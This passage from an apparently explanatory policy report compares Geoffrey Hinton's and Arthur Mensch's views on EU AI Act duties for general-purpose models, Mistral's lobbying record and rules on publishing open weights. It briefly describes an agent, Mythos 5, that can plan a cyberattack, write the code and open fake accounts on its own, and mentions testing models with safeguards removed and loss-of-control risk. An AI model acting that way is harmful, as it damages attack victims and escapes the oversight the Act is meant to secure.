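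Mistral may have outgrown it. The law presumes systemic risk above 10<sup>25</sup> training operations, and Mistral trained Large 4 on 4,000 Nvidia processors in about two months, or 5.2 million seconds. Nvidia's recent data-centre processors can do about 2.25 × 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second at a precision that developers often use for training, and large training runs typically achieve around 35% of the maximum. That gives

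4,000 × 2.25 × 10<sup>15</sup> × 0.35 × 5.2 × 10<sup>6</sup> ≈ 1.6 × 10<sup>25</sup>

With previous-generation processors, the total would be about 0.7 × 10<sup>25</sup>. So Large 4 is near the threshold and quite possibly over it. If it is over, Mistral has the same duties as OpenAI unless it can persuade the Commission that the model doesn't pose such risks.

Those duties are harder to meet with an open model. OpenAI can release a model, watch how people use it and add a filter if they misuse it. Mistral has to do nearly everything before it publishes the weights, including testing what the model can do after someone removes its safeguards. The Act lets the Commission require a company to withdraw or recall a dangerous model, but the company can't recall copies people have already downloaded.

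The rules for general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. It can demand information, evaluate models and impose fines of up to 3% of a company's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Makers of models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

The simplification package mainly affects a different part of the law, the requirements for high-risk systems such as software that screens job applicants. These were due in August 2026, but the Commission proposed postponing them in November 2025. In May 2026, negotiators for the Parliament and the member states agreed on new dates of December 2027 for most of these systems and August 2028 for AI built into products such as lifts and medical devices. The central duties for general-purpose models stayed in place, so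 in December 2026 Mistral already had to comply with the Act as a maker of models, while many companies that use those models for sensitive decisions had another year to comply.

### Mistral's record on regulation

Mistral was about seven months old when it joined the argument over the Act in November 2023. Negotiators were discussing whether to regulate foundation models, an older name for general-purpose models. Mensch argued that the law should instead apply to what people do with a model. In a statement that Willison (2023) quoted, he said that governments ban malware without regulating the programming language C, which can be used to write it. He wrote that nothing in the behaviour of language models "justifies a change in the regulatory framework".

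The comparison with C was better in 2023 than it is now. A programmer using C has to work out the attack first, but an agent like Mythos 5 can plan an attack, write the code and open the fake accounts by itself. Much of the dangerous skill is therefore in the model.

Mensch has also argued that regulators should put pressure on the companies that sell applications, because those companies will then demand reliable models from developers. This should work for faults that customers dislike, such as a chatbot that gets invoices wrong, but it doesn't work when the customer is a hacker who wants the product to cause harm.

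France, Germany and Italy took a similar line that month and proposed codes of conduct for foundation models instead of binding duties. Mistral had good access to the French government, since Cédric O, a former digital minister, advised the company and held shares in it. The deal of December 2023 still included binding duties for all general-purpose models and heavier ones for the most powerful, but it also included the partial exemption for open models. When Mistral announced its partnership with Microsoft two months later, some members of the European Parliament complained that a company they had heard described as Europe's independent alternative had been talking to a large American company.

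Mensch sounded more relaxed about the Act once it was law. In March 2025, he called it premature and too focused on technology but "in a workable state", and said Europe had bigger problems, such as its fragmented market, according to Bertuzzi (2025). Yet on 3 July he was one of 46 executives who asked for a two-year pause, which would have covered the rules for general-purpose models due to take effect a month later.

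The Commission refused to delay those rules, and a week after the letter it published a code of practice on how to comply with them. Mistral said almost at once that it would sign, while Meta refused. Companies that sign promise to assess four dangers in particular in their most powerful models: loss of control, harmful manipulation, cyberattacks, and help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Mensch's company has therefore promised to assess loss of control, the danger that worries Hinton most, at least in models above the threshold.

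Mistral fought the duties when they were proposed, tried to delay them when they were about to apply, and accepted them when it had no choice. One can read this record as opportunism or as a consistent preference for rules that are light, clear and late. Mistral's current requests for clearer thresholds and finished guidance fit that pattern. But it is now asking to improve the law, whereas Mensch's position in 2023 was that there should be no special rules for models.

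### Hinton's calls for binding rules

Hinton has moved in the opposite direction. In February 2024, he said he had not signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause because slowing AI down wouldn't solve the problem, as the economic incentives were too strong. By October 2025, he supported a prohibition on superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe.

Hinton said in August 2026 that regulation is "like the steering wheel", and that AI companies have spent a lot of money persuading people that it is the brake and development the accelerator. 凤凰网 reports that in the *Guardian* interview that autumn, he asked for compulsory safety tests for frontier models, independent third-party evaluation and common international standards. *‘We’re creating alien beings’* (Constantin, 2026) reported that he had also joined 400 scientists in calling for a global body to contain AI.

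The EU already requires the tests and some of the independent evaluation. The code expects companies to bring in outside evaluators for their most powerful models, though it allows exceptions. But the company decides whether the risk is acceptable, and unlike a new medicine, a model doesn't need a regulator's approval before release. Hinton could reasonably ask the leaders to close that gap. Doing so would affect OpenAI and Google more often than Mistral, simply because they release more models that powerful.

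Hinton and Mensch would find it harder to agree on international standards. In May, Mensch defended military AI in a reply to Pope Leo, saying that Europe's adversaries were already using AI. He may be more open to common rules for civilian models, but the same reasoning would apply to any agreement that some countries might secretly break.

### Which advice could the leaders follow together?

Much of what the two men want doesn't conflict, because they are mostly asking for different things.

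| Measure | Hinton | Mensch |
|---|---|---|
| Publishing the weights of the largest models | Against | For |
| Prohibiting superintelligence for now | For | Opposes a slowdown |
| Compulsory tests for frontier models | For | Opposed rules for models in 2023, but Mistral signed the code in 2025 |
| Common international safety standards | For | Sceptical about military AI, otherwise unclear |
| More spending on safety research | For | No known position |
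| Public support for European computing power | No known position | For |
| Preference for European suppliers | No known position | For |

The leaders could adopt the last three measures without contradicting either guest. The EU plans to buy computing time at the gigafactories in advance, and the leaders could combine two of the measures by reserving some of that time for independent researchers who test models for dangerous abilities. These researchers often lack the hardware to study the largest models, and the gigafactories need customers.

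Hinton and Mensch are also closer on compulsory tests than they appear. Mistral already has to run them for any model above the threshold, and would be at a disadvantage if a less careful competitor could skip them. Mensch would probably object to a long approval procedure, because a delay of a few months matters a great deal to a company that is already that far behind.

No compromise on publishing the largest models would completely satisfy both men. A rule could allow publication until tests show that a model, without its safeguards, would seriously help someone attack a power grid or make a biological weapon. Anthropic has said that it supports open-weight models "that don't have dangerous capabilities", according to Astral Codex Ten. But 235 companies, including Microsoft, Nvidia and Amazon, signed a letter in July 2026 defending open weights, which Willison (2026), in *Open letters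 about AI development*, interprets as an attempt to prevent limits imposed in the name of safety. One argument in the letter is that closed models aren't inherently safe, because people can breach or misuse them too. Andrew Ng, a co-founder of Coursera who shared the stage with Hinton and Li in August, accuses leading laboratories of spreading fear to get rid of free competitors.

Even a narrow rule would hurt Mistral's business. Its customers value open weights because nobody can withdraw them, and in August Mistral AI's *In-region inference, open models, and new European infrastructure for sovereign AI* (2026) told them that every company and country "must be in control of the models it uses". If its best models had to stay closed, Mistral could still install them on a customer's own servers under contract. A ministry would then have most of the protection against a cut-off, without the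 weights being public. Each extra copy could be stolen, though, so Hinton might not think this safe enough.

### Can Europe speed up and support limits on frontier AI?

Von der Leyen has asked for both limits and a European industry, with her call in September for pacing frontier models and her €500 billion in November. The best argument that she can have both is that a European industry would make European limits credible. At present, if an American company refused to follow the AI Act, the Commission could fine it or force its model off the market, but European businesses that depend on the model would suffer too. With a good European alternative, the Commission could be strict without hurting those businesses as much, so Mensch's programme would help to enforce the limits Hinton wants. Most of what Europe needs from AI, in factories and hospitals for example, also doesn't require a frontier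 model, so limits on the most dangerous systems would do Europe little harm.

On the other side, governments tend to protect the companies they have paid for. Mensch wants Mistral to reach the frontier within months rather than remain a cheap reserve. Any limit would then apply to a company that the same governments had financed and made their supplier. They would find it hard to tell Mistral to stop just as the investment began to pay off, and harder to persuade Washington or Beijing to hold back while Europe was catching up. If Mistral also published the weights, every advance would go to countries and criminals that had accepted no limits.

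The events of 2023 make this second argument difficult to dismiss. France opposed binding rules for models when Mistral was a few months old, had few customers and was far from the frontier. Both policies can work together while Europe is behind, but the governments would be wise to agree now on which abilities should rule out publishing a model's weights, before Mistral has such a model to sell.
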